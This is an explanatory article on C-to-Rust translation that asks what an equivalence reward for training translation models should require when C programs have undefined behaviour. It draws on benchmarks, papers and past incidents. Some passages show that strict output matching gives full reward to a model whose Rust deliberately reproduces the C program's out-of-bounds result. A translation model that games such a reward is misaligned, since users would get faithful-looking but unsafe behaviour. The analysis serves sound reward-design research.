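# Reproducing or fixing C memory errors in AI translation to Rust: what an equivalence reward should require

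## What C leaves undefined, what Rust does instead, and how translations are rewarded

C-to-Rust translation converts existing C programs into Rust. Most operating systems and much network and embedded software are written in C. Rust is a newer language of comparable speed whose compiler and run-time checks rule out most memory errors. A memory error is an access to memory that the program should not touch, such as a read past the end of an array. Attackers use these errors to steal data or take over machines. Memory errors account for about 70% of the vulnerabilities in Microsoft's code, according to *Automatically Translating C to Rust*, an article in Communications of the ACM. Rewriting old C by hand is slow and expensive, so researchers have built automatic translators, first with hand-written rules and more recently with large language models. DARPA, the US defence research agency, funds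 a programme on the problem called TRACTOR.

Training a model to translate C into Rust requires some signal of whether the Rust is correct. The common choice is to run both programs on the same inputs and reward equal output. This works when the C language defines what the program should do. On some inputs, however, the C program reads outside an array or overflows a signed integer, and the language places no requirements on its behavior. If the C program prints a number anyway, a translation that prints the same number is rewarded, while a safe translation that stops with an error is not.

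### Undefined behaviour in C

An operation has undefined behaviour when the C standard places no requirement on what the program does. The program may crash, continue with a wrong number or do anything else, and the compiler still conforms to the standard. Svoboda's *Undefined Behavior in the C Programming Language*, a draft white paper for the C standards committee, explains the reasoning with a five-element array and the assignment `a[x] = 0`. If x is 42, a language could require an error message, an exit or a larger array, but the program would then have to keep track of where every array ends and test x before the access. C omits this test to keep programs fast and compilers simple. Without the test, the program cannot detect that x is out of bounds, so the standard cannot require a particular response.

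Four kinds of undefined behaviour come up again and again in translation.

An out-of-bounds read accesses an array element that does not exist, and it is undefined in C even when other valid data sits at that position in memory. *Examples of Undefined Behavior for Annex J.2 in C23*, by Svoboda, illustrates this with a matrix of seven rows and five columns and a loop that swaps the two indices and so accesses column 5 of row 0. Columns are numbered 0 to 4, so this access is undefined even though that position in memory holds the first element of the next row.

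Signed overflow occurs when the result of arithmetic on signed integers does not fit the type. A 32-bit `int` holds values up to 2,147,483,647, and adding 1 to that value is undefined. C defines unsigned arithmetic as wrapping, meaning that the bits beyond the width of the type are dropped and the program continues, so the largest `unsigned int` plus 1 is 0. Svoboda illustrates the difference with `x = (x * 4) / 4`. If x is an unsigned 32-bit integer holding 2,000,000,000, the multiplication wraps to 3,705,032,704 and the division gives 926,258,176, which is the correct result. If x is signed, the compiler may assume that overflow never happens, cancel the multiplication against the division and leave x unchanged. According to GNU's *Basics of Integer Overflow*, the wrapping guarantee covers only types at least as wide as `unsigned int`. Compilers widen narrower types, such as `unsigned short`,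 before doing the arithmetic, and arithmetic on the widened values can overflow, which is undefined.

Use after free is an access through a pointer to memory that the program has already freed. The textbook case is a loop that frees each node of a linked list and then reads the next node's address from the freed node. The loop often appears to work because the old bytes are still in place.

An uninitialised read uses a variable before the program has assigned it a value. In one of Svoboda's examples, a function sets `sign` to 1 for a positive number and -1 for a negative number, but doesn't set it for zero. The caller then tests whether `sign` is below zero. When the number is 0, the result depends on whatever was already in that memory.

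A program that contains one of these operations can still be well defined on some inputs. For example, the committee's study group on undefined behaviour holds that a program that reads an index from the keyboard and uses it without a check is well defined on every run in which the index is in range. The standard's requirements lapse only when a run reaches the bad operation, and anything the program printed before that point must still be correct. Whether a fault occurs therefore depends on the input as well as the code. A fault-triggering input is a test input on which the C program executes undefined behaviour. On every other input, the standard and the platform account for the C program's behaviour.

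Undefined operations in C usually do something ordinary, which makes comparing outputs harder. Svoboda tabulates the conventions: signed overflow wraps, an uninitialised read returns whatever is there, and following a null pointer stops the program. Programmers get used to these results, but an optimising compiler can change them. For example, programmers often guard against overflow with `if (x + 1 > x)`. For a signed x the condition can fail only if `x + 1` overflows, so many compilers treat it as always true and delete the test, though they often keep it at low optimisation settings. The same source code can therefore behave differently on the developer's machine and in the shipped product. Anyone who wants to judge a translation against a C program's output has to choose a reference binary, which is the original program as compiled by one compiler with one set of flags.

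### What Rust does in the same four cases

Safe Rust, which programmers use by default, has none of these kinds of undefined behaviour. The compiler rejects two of the four faults.

The Rust compiler rejects uninitialised reads. It requires every branch to assign a variable before its first use and otherwise stops with the error "use of possibly uninitialized", as Rust's *Checked Uninitialized Memory* shows. Someone translating the `sign` function above must therefore choose a value to return when the input is zero. No choice is more faithful than another, because the C program has no defined value there.

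Use after free does not compile in safe Rust either. Each object on the heap, the memory that a program requests and returns as it runs, has a single owner, typically a pointer of type `Box`. Other code borrows the object through references, which cannot free it. *Automatically Translating C to Rust* gives the example of a function that receives a fraction. If the function takes a reference, it cannot free the fraction. If it takes the `Box`, ownership moves into the function, and the compiler reports a type error if the caller uses the fraction afterward.

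Array indices are mostly unknown until the program runs, so Rust checks them then. An index at or beyond the length causes a panic, Rust's controlled stop when a run-time check fails. In The Rust Book's *Data Types*, a program asks for an index into a five-element array, and when the user types 10, it exits with the message "index out of bounds: the len is 5 but the index is 10". If the bad index is a constant in the source, the compiler rejects the program, as in an example from Code Maven's *Out of bound for arrays*. Rust can check indices at run time because an array has a known length, and a slice, the usual way to pass part of an array, combines a pointer with a length. A C pointer has no length attached, and *From C to Idiomatic Rust* (2026) describes the difficulty that a translator cannot always recover one from the C code. *&inator* (2026), which presents a tool that infers Rust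 types for the interfaces of C programs, assumes that a safe translation of a faulty program will likely panic where the C would follow a null pointer or read past a buffer.

Integer overflow differs from the other cases because its outcome in Rust depends on the build settings. Rust's *Behavior not considered unsafe* classes overflow as a programmer's error, not undefined behaviour, and the program must either panic or wrap. The overflow-checks setting determines which. According to Rust's *Profiles*, the checks are on by default in the development (debug) and test profiles. They are off by default in the benchmark profile and in the release profile, which produces the optimised program that users receive. One line in a project's configuration file reverses the default. *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust* (2026) includes a real example, CVE-2016-9108,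 a published integer-overflow vulnerability. Its Rust translation panics in a debug build and wraps silently in a release build.

Programmers who want the same result in every build can specify how overflow is handled. `a.wrapping_add(b)` always wraps, while `a.checked_add(b)` returns the sum if it fits and `None` if it does not, leaving the caller to decide what to do. Subtraction, multiplication and other arithmetic operations have matching methods.

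C's unsigned arithmetic wraps by definition, so a faithful translation often needs Rust's wrapping methods, and their presence is not suspicious in itself. Omitting them when they are needed is a mistake. *Re-Testing LLM-Based C-to-Rust Translations Against Their Original C* (2026) found such a mistake in the published output of FLOURINE, a system that accepts a translation once a fuzzer (a program that generates test inputs in bulk) has found the two versions equivalent. In one function, the C multiplies unsigned numbers and legitimately wraps, but the Rust panics.

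Rust code inside a block marked `unsafe` can do a few things that safe code cannot, chiefly read or write through a raw pointer, which has no bounds or lifetime checks. Safe code can still create raw pointers. The ordinary checks stay on inside the block, so `a[i]` with a bad index still panics there, but raw pointers are enough to bring back C's memory errors. C2Rust, a widely used rule-based translator, turns C pointers into raw pointers almost one for one, and the Rust compiler will not catch a use after free in its output. Reading through a raw pointer to invalid memory is undefined in Rust, as it is in C.

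### A function with two faults

The following C function averages two neighbouring elements of an array.

```c
struct rec { int a[2]; int limit; };

int mid(struct rec r, int i) {
    return (r.a[i] + r.a[i+1]) / 2;
}
```

With a = {4, 6} and i = 0, `mid` returns 5. That is correct, and any C compiler must deliver it.

With `a = {2000000000, 2000000000}` and `i = 0`, the sum should be 4,000,000,000, which does not fit in a 32-bit `int`. Compiled code usually wraps, which amounts to subtracting 2³² and gives -294,967,296. The function then halves this and returns -147,483,648 as the average of two positive numbers.

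With a = {4, 6}, limit = 10 and i = 1, the function reads `a[1]` and `a[2]`, but `a[2]` does not exist. The next integer in memory is `limit`, so the compiled program usually returns 8, the average of 6 and 10. As with the matrix, the read is undefined even though there is a valid object at that address.

A plain translation into safe Rust looks much the same. The index is a `usize`, the unsigned integer type Rust uses for array positions, and `i32` is a signed 32-bit integer, like C's `int` on ordinary machines.

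```rust
struct Rec { a: [i32; 2], limit: i32 }

fn mid(r: Rec, i: usize) -> i32 {
    (r.a[i] + r.a[i + 1]) / 2
}
```

| Input | C, usual compiled result | Rust, debug build | Rust, release build |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = {4, 6}, i = 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| a = {2000000000, 2000000000}, i = 0 | -147483648 | panic (overflow) | -147483648 |
| a = {4, 6}, limit = 10, i = 1 | 8 | panic (index) | panic (index) |

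C and Rust both discard the fractional part in integer division, so the differences come from the overflow. A translator could handle the overflow in several ways. Replacing the `+` between the two elements with `wrapping_add` gives -147483648 in both builds. Using `checked_add` lets the function report an error. Adding in 64-bit integers gives 2,000,000,000, which is the true midpoint and presumably what the C programmer wanted.

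### Paying for equal output

*Towards Reliable C-to-Rust Translation with Rule-Guided Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical reward of this kind. Most collections of C functions come without tests, so the paper's system, TRAVEL, generates its own tests. The loop runs as follows.

1. A language model reads the C function and writes test inputs for it. TRAVEL uses five per function.
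2. The system runs the original C on those inputs and records the outputs.
3. The model in training writes a Rust translation, and the system compiles it and runs it on the same inputs.
4. The system compares each Rust output with the recorded C output.
5. It pays the model, in TRAVEL's case more for a larger share of matching outputs, though payment rules vary from one system to another.

Steps 2 to 4 are a form of differential testing, which means running two programs on the same inputs and comparing their behavior. For step 5, TRAVEL has the model write several translations of the same function and scores each one against the group's average. Training then makes the better-than-average translations more likely. TRAVEL adds a second reward for the quality of the model's reasoning. Comparing outputs can also help select among finished translations. Before this training stage, TRAVEL searches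 through many possible translations and marks one as a success only if all five outputs match.

For `mid` the only output is a return value, but whole programs have more to compare. The tests in *TRACTOR Benchmark for Evaluating C to Rust Translators* (Okhravi, Ogden and colleagues, 2026) check standard output, standard error and the return code. For libraries they check the state that the caller can see, and the fuller version of the tests also checks the files that the program created, changed or deleted. If the Rust translation panics, the comparison shows an error message and a failing return code where the C program may have printed a number and exited normally.

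Nothing in the loop records how the C program arrived at its output, so the 5 and the 8 that `mid` returns go into the answer key in the same way. Suppose the test inputs for `mid` are the three in the table and the reward uses strict output matching, which credits a translation on an input only if its output equals the reference binary's. The plain safe translation matches on one of the three inputs in a debug build and on two in a release build, even though the Rust source is identical. The version with 64-bit sums, arguably the best code among the translations, matches on one of the three in either build.

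A translation that matches on all three is easy to write. It uses `wrapping_add` for the sum and adds a branch that takes `r.limit` as the second number when i is 1. It needs no `unsafe` block and has no memory errors, but it contains a reproduced fault, which is Rust code that yields the output the C program gave because of undefined behaviour. It earns the full reward under strict output matching. Every one of these translations would also pass under refinement, a looser standard that accepts any behaviour where the C program's behaviour is undefined.

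## Choosing what the Rust must match

The translations of `mid` all return 5 when a = {4, 6} and i = 0, but they disagree on the two fault-triggering inputs. Which translation is correct depends on whether it has to match the output of the compiled C program, the C standard, or the programmer's intent. These can set different requirements for a fault-triggering input.

### The reference binary

Strict output matching takes the compiled program as the authority. Write Cbin(x) for the output of the reference binary on input x, and Rust(x) for the output of the translation. The requirement is:

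> for every tested x, Rust(x) = Cbin(x)

For `mid`, the Rust must reproduce both the wrapped average and the 8 that comes from reading past the array.

This rule needs only a compiler and some inputs, and is easy to put in a prompt. Schesch and Ernst, in *Agentic C to Rust translation*, present ACTOR, a system that gives a whole C project to a coding agent. Its prompt for libraries requires byte-identical output and includes the instruction "Do NOT fix bugs in the original C code". A second step tests the Rust against the C, which is the ground truth throughout. The prompt in *Lifting the Preprocessor with Oxidize* (2026) also requires the Rust to preserve the original's observable behaviour. The agent should prefer safe Rust but may use `unsafe` blocks where the C semantics absolutely need them, which it could take as permission to read past an array through a raw pointer.

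However, Cbin depends on more than the C source. In an example from GNU's *Optimizations That Break Wraparound Arithmetic*, `(i * 2000) / 1000` with a 32-bit signed `i` of 1073742 gives -2147483 if the compiled code wraps, but the mathematically correct 2147484 if the compiler simplifies the expression to `i * 2`. GNU also notes that GCC's options for handling signed overflow apply module by module, so two files of one program can follow different rules. One comparison of a Linux video parser with its Rust version depended on a compiler flag.

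The standard gives a compiler similar freedom with `mid`. Both `r.a[i]` and `r.a[i+1]` exist only when `i` is 0, so a compiler may treat `i` as 0 and always average the two elements. The call with i = 1 would then return 5 instead of 8. On the overflowing input, a compiler may add in a 64-bit register and return 2,000,000,000. Compilers usually do neither, but a reward that requires 8 still requires the Rust to match one compiler's choice.

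The result of a bad read also depends on memory layout. If `limit` and the array were separate local variables instead of fields of one structure, the read would return whatever the compiler had placed next to the array, and a new compiler version could change that. Some faults, such as uninitialised reads, can give different results on two runs of the same binary, so the Rust would have no fixed result to match.

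Schesch and Ernst traced three of ACTOR's failures on the TRACTOR benchmark to undefined behaviour in the C programs: one passed the wrong type to `scanf`, one called `atoi` on an out-of-range number, and one wrote past the end of an array. They point out that no Rust program is guaranteed to reproduce such results, which may depend on the compiler, the libraries, the operating system and the processor. The Rust could call the original C library, but that gives up the safety that motivated the translation.

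### The C standard, through refinement

Compiler researchers had to settle a similar question, because an optimising compiler also replaces one program with another and has to preserve its meaning. Leroy (2009), in *A formally verified compiler back-end*, sets out the options for CompCert, a C compiler that comes with a machine-checked proof of correctness. Requiring the source and the compiled program to have exactly the same behaviours is too strict. C often allows several orders of evaluation, for example, and the compiler has to pick one. The usual requirement therefore runs in one direction: everything the new program can do must be something the old program was allowed to do. This is refinement, and for a translation it reads:

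> Beh(Rust) ⊆ Beh(C)

Beh(P) is the set of traces that program P can produce. Kim, Ryu and Hong (2026), in *C-to-Rust Translation Validation at the LLVM IR Level via AI-Assisted Refinement Proof*, whose tool R2C2 proves this relation for individual translations, define a trace as the list of a program's interactions with its environment, followed by its final value. They build the set case by case:

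- A returned value contributes one trace, which ends with that value.
- An interaction, such as reading input, contributes traces for every possible response.
- A free choice contributes the traces of all its options.
- Undefined behaviour contributes every possible trace.

Because the input is part of the trace, the requirement applies separately to each input. For `mid` with a = {4, 6} and i = 0, Beh(C) contains only the trace that ends in 5, so the Rust must return 5. For each input that triggers a fault, Beh(C) contains every trace that begins with that input, so a panic is acceptable, and so are -147,483,648, 2,000,000,000 and 8.

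It matters that undefined behaviour stands for every trace. Leroy instead treats "going wrong" as a separate behaviour. Under plain refinement, a source program that always goes wrong must then compile to one that also goes wrong, so a compiler could not delete an unused division by zero. He therefore requires refinement only for safe programs, those that can never go wrong. This suits people who verify their source code before compiling it, but it requires too little of a translator working on old C. `mid` is not safe because it goes wrong on some inputs, so the rule would not even require the 5.

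Under refinement, as in the C standard, anything printed before the fault must still be correct. *Combining Small-Step and Big-Step Semantics to Verify Loop Optimizations* (2026) states this rule for compilers in general. *Trace-Relating Compiler Correctness and Secure Compilation* (2019) gives CompCert's version, in which a compiled program's trace is either a trace of the source or starts with everything the source produces before its undefined behaviour. Suppose a C program prints a header and then reads outside an array. A Rust version that prints the header and then panics is a refinement. A version that checks all its indices at the start and panics before printing is not a refinement, although many programmers would prefer it.

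The result also depends on which behaviours the C implementation defines. Svoboda notes that an implementation may define what the standard leaves undefined, and that some do so for signed overflow and even for out-of-bounds writes. GCC's `-fwrapv` option makes signed overflow wrap. In a project that relies on it, the overflowing call to `mid` has a defined result, -147483648, and a panic there is a translation error. R2C2 has a related problem because it compares the two programs after compiling both to LLVM IR, the intermediate language that Clang and the Rust compiler share. The C compiler may already have replaced undefined behaviour with a specific behaviour, so the check can fail for a Rust program that does refine the C source.

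The main weakness of refinement as a basis for rewards is that it accepts too much after a fault. *Denotation-based Compositional Compiler Verification* (2024) states that if the source program could abort, the compiled one may finish normally, run forever or abort. A version of `mid` that returns 999 for i = 1 is therefore as good a refinement as one that panics. Compiler writers accept this because they assume that the programmer has kept the program free of undefined behaviour, but people translate old C to Rust largely because that assumption fails.

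*Solving the memory safety problem, once and for all* (Wallach, 2026), by the manager of DARPA's TRACTOR program, has an example that shows how far the freedom extends. A C program copies its argument into an eight-byte buffer, compares it with the password `s3cr8tpw`, and prints a welcome if a success flag is set. A long argument runs past the buffer and overwrites the flag, so the program can welcome someone with the wrong password. Strict output matching would require the Rust to do the same. Refinement would not, but it would also allow the Rust to reject the correct password, because copying that password is undefined behaviour in the C. Its eight characters and the zero byte that ends every C string take nine bytes, one more than the buffer holds.

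Many checkers use a simpler rule in place of full refinement. They require equality on inputs that meet a safety condition and nothing on the rest. Dasu, Santra and colleagues (2026), in *Heimdall*, do this for eBPF programs, which are small programs that run inside the Linux kernel. Leaving out the kernel's data tables, which they compare as well, their definition is:

> for every input x, Φ(x) implies out_C(x) = out_Rust(x)

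Here Φ is the safety condition, and out_C and out_Rust are the two programs' outputs. If the C program is deterministic and Φ means "no undefined behaviour occurs", this requirement is close to refinement without the rule about output before the fault. Dasu and colleagues instead require equality only when every call to a kernel helper function succeeds. They also model uninitialised memory as zero, so a C program that sends old stack bytes to the user counts as equal to a Rust program that fills those bytes with zeros.

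Testers can approximate such a condition with sanitizers, compiler instrumentation that reports certain kinds of undefined behaviour as a program runs. *CompCert4Lean* (2026), a port of CompCert to the Lean proof assistant, compares the old and new compilers on a large set of C programs. If a sanitizer reports a fault in a program, agreement between the two compilers on that program does not count as evidence that the port is right. According to the paper, a program without a report may still have undefined behaviour.

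### What the programmer intended

Refinement and conditional equality still require the Rust to copy mistakes whose behavior C defines. One of the eBPF programs in *Heimdall*, `biostacks`, fetches a command's name into a 16-byte array but passes the size of the array's address, eight bytes, instead of the size of the array, so it cuts the name short on ordinary inputs. Dasu and colleagues find that a correct Rust version differs from the C, and that the two can be equivalent only once someone fixes the C.

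Only a reference to the program's purpose can credit the repair directly. Leroy's notation covers this case too. A specification is a condition Spec on behaviours, and a program satisfies it if all the program's behaviours do. The translation is correct if:

> for every behaviour B in Beh(Rust), Spec(B) holds

Leroy uses a weaker requirement, that the compiled program satisfies the specification whenever the source does. If the specification is "print a prime number", the source may print 7 and the compiled program 11. But Leroy's specifications rule out going wrong, so a C program that goes wrong fails its specification, and the requirement doesn't constrain its translation.

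The specification for `mid` is presumably to return the average of two neighbouring elements, which is 5 on the ordinary input and 2,000,000,000 on the overflowing one. For i = 1 there is no second element to average. The programmer may have wanted an error, wanted the last element alone, or trusted callers never to pass 1, and the code is consistent with all three.

| Input to `mid` | Reference binary | C standard, through refinement | Intended specification |
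|---|---|---|---|
| a = {4, 6}, i = 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| a = {2000000000, 2000000000}, i = 0 | -147483648 | anything | 2000000000, presumably |
| a = {4, 6}, limit = 10, i = 1 | 8 | anything | unknown, perhaps an error |

The negative average is plainly a mistake, but wrapping is not always a mistake. GNU notes that some C programs assume signed overflow wraps, even though the standard does not guarantee it. In a hash function, for example, the programmer may have wanted the wrapped result.

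A reward can use the intention behind the C code only if someone has written it down, and usually nobody has. Schesch and Ernst call correctness "unknowable" for this reason and treat agreement with the C on hidden tests as an imperfect proxy. Wallach observes that old code often lacks sophisticated tests, and asks what it means for a translation to be equivalent if the code is the specification. His example is a one-line C program that greets the person named in its first argument. Without an argument, C2Rust's translation crashes, as the C does, while a hand-written translation greets an empty name. Printing an error message would be just as reasonable.

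The lack of a specification also affects inputs on which the C is well defined. Schesch and Ernst attribute nine ACTOR failures to the way the programs process input. In some, the C program silently truncated long input, while the Rust processed all of it. They consider the Rust output arguably better in all nine cases, but the test harness marked it wrong. It would generally fail under refinement too, because truncating input is usually defined behaviour in C.

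Hand-written tests can supply part of the intention, but they can also contradict the C. Schesch and Ernst ran ACTOR on 87 projects from CRUST-Bench, a set of C repositories with hand-written Rust tests. ACTOR passed 56 without seeing the tests and 82 when it could use them. In 21 of the 26 projects that ACTOR passed only with the tests, they found that the tests expected something a translator could not have worked out from the C. In one, the C library prints a newline after each entry and the Rust test expects none. Before rewarding a translation for passing such tests, a designer should check that the C passes them too and, if it does not, decide whether the C or the test is right.

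Another option is to specify only what every correct program must do. Dasu and colleagues have no specifications for their eBPF programs, so they enforce a list of obligations, for example that a program initialises every byte it publishes and passes the right buffer size to each helper. Any violation is a defect, whatever the program is for. A reward for ordinary C could require memory safety in the same way. This would rule out reading past the array in `mid`, but it would not specify what to return instead.

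### The rules of the TRACTOR benchmark

MIT Lincoln Laboratory evaluates the translators in DARPA's TRACTOR programme. In its September 2026 benchmark report, Okhravi and colleagues accept that the C standard gives no single correct output for undefined behaviour. They still expect the Rust to reproduce any output that the reference binary, the C program compiled with clang/LLVM on the evaluation platform, produces deterministically. They summarise this as "C means what LLVM does", and they count a translation that silently changes the output as incorrect.

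The evaluators do not apply this rule automatically to the faults they know about. Each test vector records a program's inputs and expected outputs, and can include a `has_ub` field that describes undefined behaviour on that input. Cando, the tool that runs the vectors, skips any vector with this field. The evaluators assess those cases separately and informally, and plan better automatic detection for later rounds.

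The benchmark also assesses safety, by counting operations that need `unsafe` and by examining how translators handle undefined behaviour, especially exploitable memory errors. The evaluators ask whether the translator recognised the fault, whether it preserved the program's behaviour or altered it (for example, by skipping inputs that would corrupt memory), and whether it wrote safe or unsafe Rust. Okhravi and colleagues call the best way to handle undefined behaviour unclear, but they consider changing the behaviour silently, without the developer's involvement, the most dangerous option. They rank preserving it higher because the translation at least matches the original, though it loses some of the safety that translation should bring. They describe error handling, whether explicit or through Rust's own checks, as "a competing approach".

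| What the Rust does on a fault-triggering input | Automated score without the flag | Automated score with `has_ub` | Safety assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the C program's output | pass | skipped | better than a silent change, but less safe |
| Panics or reports an error | fail, if the C printed a result and exited normally | skipped | a competing approach |
| Silently gives a different output | fail | skipped | worst |

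The fidelity rule and the flag are compatible. The rule defines correctness for every input, and the flag limits where the automated score applies it. On flagged vectors the score, like conditional equality, sets no requirement. On a vector whose fault nobody has noticed, it requires strict output matching. Silent changes count against a translation under both the rule and the safety assessment. The two differ on panics, which fail to reproduce the binary's output but may be a good way to handle a memory error. DARPA's *Translating All C to Rust* describes the programme's goal as eliminating the entire class of memory-safety vulnerabilities in C programs, and for that goal a panic is clearly better than a faithful out-of-bounds read.

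Much depends on whether the evaluators notice the fault. Suppose the benchmark included the three inputs to `mid`. If the evaluators flagged both faults, only the ordinary input would count, and every translation that returns 5 there would get full marks, including one that returns 999 on the other two. Without the flags, the version that imitates the bad read would again score higher. ACTOR's three failures suggest that missed faults are a real risk, since the vectors that counted in those tests evidently included some with undefined behaviour. But flagging every fault can also exclude important behaviour. In Wallach's password program, a careful evaluator would have to flag the correct password, and the score would then skip the main thing the program does.

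An evaluation team can set difficult vectors aside for people to review, but a training reward has to score large numbers of translations automatically. If the reward uses only the fidelity rule, it rewards the model for returning 8 from `mid`. If it skips the flagged inputs, the model gets no reward for handling them safely.

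## Arguments for keeping the original's faults and for fixing them

Whoever sets the reward for `mid` has to decide whether the 8 is worth keeping. Maintainers of C libraries, compilers and Linux distributions have faced similar decisions for decades, because software comes to rely on faults. When a new version deliberately keeps an old version's mistakes for those who depend on them, programmers call it bug compatibility.

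### Callers that depend on a fault

The Linux kernel's developers practise bug compatibility as a rule. In a comment quoted in *Quick tip* (2011), Linus Torvalds, who leads them, said they try to preserve unintended side effects that people depend on unless there is a major reason not to. A translator could adopt the same rule, because users build scripts, files and other programs around what a C program does and rarely know which parts of that behaviour the C standard guarantees.

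Torvalds was complaining about glibc, the C library on most Linux systems. Its `memcpy` function copies a block of bytes. C leaves the result undefined if the source and destination overlap, and provides `memmove` for that case. Suppose a buffer holds ABCDEF and a program copies the last four letters to the front, one byte at a time. Starting with the first byte gives CDEFEF, which is what the programmer wanted. Starting with the last byte gives EFEFEF, because the copy overwrites C and D before reading them. The traditional `memcpy` started with the first byte, so programs that misused it this way worked.

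Then glibc's developers wrote a faster version for some Intel processors that could start copying from the other end. Fedora, a Linux distribution, shipped it in late 2010, and Adobe's Flash player broke. LWN's *Glibc change exposing bugs* warned of sound corruption and other strange faults. Torvalds (2011) reported the change as a bug in glibc. He accepted that overlapping copies are technically undefined, but objected that the change had broken existing programs for no benefit. In the discussion on glibc's Sourceware bug tracker, he added that `memcpy` now acted differently on different machines, so a developer's tests were almost worthless for predicting what users would see. He wanted `memcpy` to handle overlap on every machine, which would take a few extra processor cycles.

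Ulrich Drepper, who maintained glibc, refused to hold back a correct library for programs that called it incorrectly. The developers settled on giving existing binaries the behaviour of `memmove` and newly linked programs the faster copy. Drepper expected programmers to discover their mistakes when they rebuilt and tested. Another participant replied that nobody can test every path through a program.

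The episode is good evidence for bug compatibility in libraries. Someone who translates a C library to Rust, like glibc's developers, has callers they cannot see or repair. The argument is weaker for a whole program, because the translator can see all the internal callers and outsiders depend only on the results. Anyone translating Flash could use Rust's `copy_within`, a safe method that handles overlap in both directions. It removes the undefined behaviour and keeps the result that users relied on, CDEFEF, on every processor. Strict output matching would reward this only if the reference binary ran on a machine with the old copying order, because on another machine the expected answer could be EFEFEF.

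One participant in the glibc discussion pointed out that an overlapping copy can come from a wrong length, in which case tolerating the overlap hides the real mistake and stopping is safer. Fedora's developers also disagreed about whether breaking faulty callers does any good. Kreuter (2010), in *Fixing the glibc adobe flash incompatibility*, considered a crash a good way to point out a bug, but people who hear distorted sound cannot trace it to an overlapping copy. A translation should avoid what the new `memcpy` did, which was to change the old result without reporting an error.

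### Authority to change behaviour

A translator usually knows less about a program than its owners do. An odd result may be a mistake or something a customer requested twenty years ago, and the translator can't tell which from the code. TRACTOR's evaluators consider a silent change worse than a reproduced fault, and they want the developer involved in any change.

*Lessons from the Debian/OpenSSL Fiasco* (Cox, 2008) describes how a well-meant repair went badly wrong in Debian, another Linux distribution. Debian's developers package OpenSSL, a cryptography library that collects unpredictable data in a pool and derives keys from it. Some of OpenSSL's code filled only part of a buffer and then mixed the whole buffer into the pool, including the uninitialised bytes. The library's developers did this on purpose, because they thought leftover memory might add some unpredictability and could do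 no harm. It caused Valgrind, a tool that reports memory errors, to produce many warnings.

A Debian maintainer traced the warnings to two almost identical lines. One was optional, and OpenSSL already had a setting to turn it off. The other was essential because it added callers' unpredictable data to the pool. He asked OpenSSL's mailing list about removing both and received two favourable replies. After he removed the essential line, the only input to the pool that still varied much was the running process's ID number. An affected machine could therefore generate only 32,767 different keys of a given type and size for SSH, which people use to log in to remote computers. *New openssl packages fix predictable random number generator* (Weimer, 2008), Debian's security advisory, dates the first faulty package to September 2006. Debian announced the problem in May 2008 and told users to replace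 all the keys they had generated with the faulty packages.

This is the best historical case for leaving strange code alone, but OpenSSL did not need the uninitialised bytes. The day after the advisory, Laurie (2008) noted in *The perils of security tools* that C leaves such a read undefined, and said he was inclined to remove it from OpenSSL. The damage came from also discarding the initialised bytes, which changed behaviour that C defines. Refinement would forbid this change for calls with a completely filled buffer but allow it for partly filled buffers, because it requires so little after a fault.

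An ordinary Rust translation would have made the narrow repair almost automatically. Safe Rust requires every byte of the buffer to have a value, so the programmer would typically fill it with 100 zeros and then read the random data over them. The pool would receive the data followed by some zeros, and Cox notes that extra data never hurts the pool.

The Debian maintainer asked before making the change, so permission alone was not enough. Cox blames the lack of a proper code review in which an OpenSSL developer would have seen the old and new files side by side. A translator can act on this by listing every input on which the Rust deliberately differs from the C. The argument from authority supports such a list and rules out silent repairs, but it doesn't require the translator to reproduce the fault.

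### Checking equality by machine

Fidelity also has the practical advantage that a program can check it without knowing what the software is for. *Ladybird adopts Rust, with help from AI* (Kling, 2026) describes using coding agents to port part of a web browser's JavaScript engine from C++ to Rust. Kling required byte-for-byte identical output from the start. The port took about two weeks, produced about 25,000 lines of Rust, and caused no regressions in 52,898 tests of the JavaScript standard or 12,461 of the browser's own tests. He also browsed the web with both versions running in lockstep and compared their output on every piece of JavaScript.

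No reviewer could check that much behaviour by hand. A rule that allows exceptions for faults also requires a person or tool to find the faults first.

But Kling's components have a single right answer for each input, and he had an extensive test suite for them. OpenSSL's random numbers differ on every run by design, so there is no expected output to compare them with. Cox could not think of a plausible test that would have found Debian's mistake, because each sequence of numbers looked random on its own and the problem appeared only when different machines or runs produced the same sequence. An output can also match the original's and still not be worth having, as with the 8 from `mid`.

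### Panics and outages

Some memory errors do no visible harm in C, and replacing them with a panic can stop a working program. GCC's bug tracker records an example from a video encoder in SPEC CPU 2006, a set of programs for measuring processor speed. A loop adds up the 16 elements of an array, but it fetches the next element before testing whether it has finished. It therefore reads a seventeenth element, which doesn't exist, and discards the value. A line-by-line translation into safe Rust would panic every time it reached the end of this loop. The translated encoder would never encode a video, but it would satisfy refinement, because the C has undefined behaviour on every run that reaches that point.

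An outage at Cloudflare, which relays traffic for many websites, gives some idea of the harm a panic can do in production. Prince (2025) explains in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* that a configuration file grew beyond its limit of 200 entries. The company's newer proxy, written in Rust, detected the problem but called `unwrap` on the resulting error, which made it panic. Visitors to customers' websites got error pages, and most traffic took about three hours to recover. The older proxy kept running with the same file but gave every request a bot score of zero, so customers who blocked bots by score would have turned away many real visitors.

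The incident is only an analogy, because its cause was not a memory error. It does show that whether stopping or carrying on is better depends on who is affected. Customers without bot rules were better off on the old proxy, while customers with them got wrong decisions and no error message to explain them. Cloudflare fixed the problem by restoring an earlier version of the file, and a program that handled the error could have fallen back to that version automatically.

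The encoder's bad read can also be fixed without a panic. A GCC developer moved the read inside the loop, so that it happens only for elements that exist, and the sum stays the same. A reward that counts panics as the only safe response would not credit this repair, although strict output matching would.

*Code Quality Analysis of Translations from C to Rust* (Tadesse, Nitin and colleagues, 2026) examines a similar choice in code that handles memory shortages. It compares three automatic translators with human-written Rust on seven of GNU's standard command-line programs. One function, `xrealloc`, resizes a block of memory. TranslationGym, in which a language model translates the C directly, produces a version that panics if the allocation fails or if the caller asks for zero bytes. C2SaferRust, which uses a language model to improve C2Rust's output, produces a version that returns a null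 pointer when given a null pointer and a size of zero.

Tadesse and colleagues prefer the null pointer to a panic because the caller can handle a null pointer, and they warn that a panic can leave work unfinished. But they recommend a third option, Rust's `Result` type, which holds either a value or an error.

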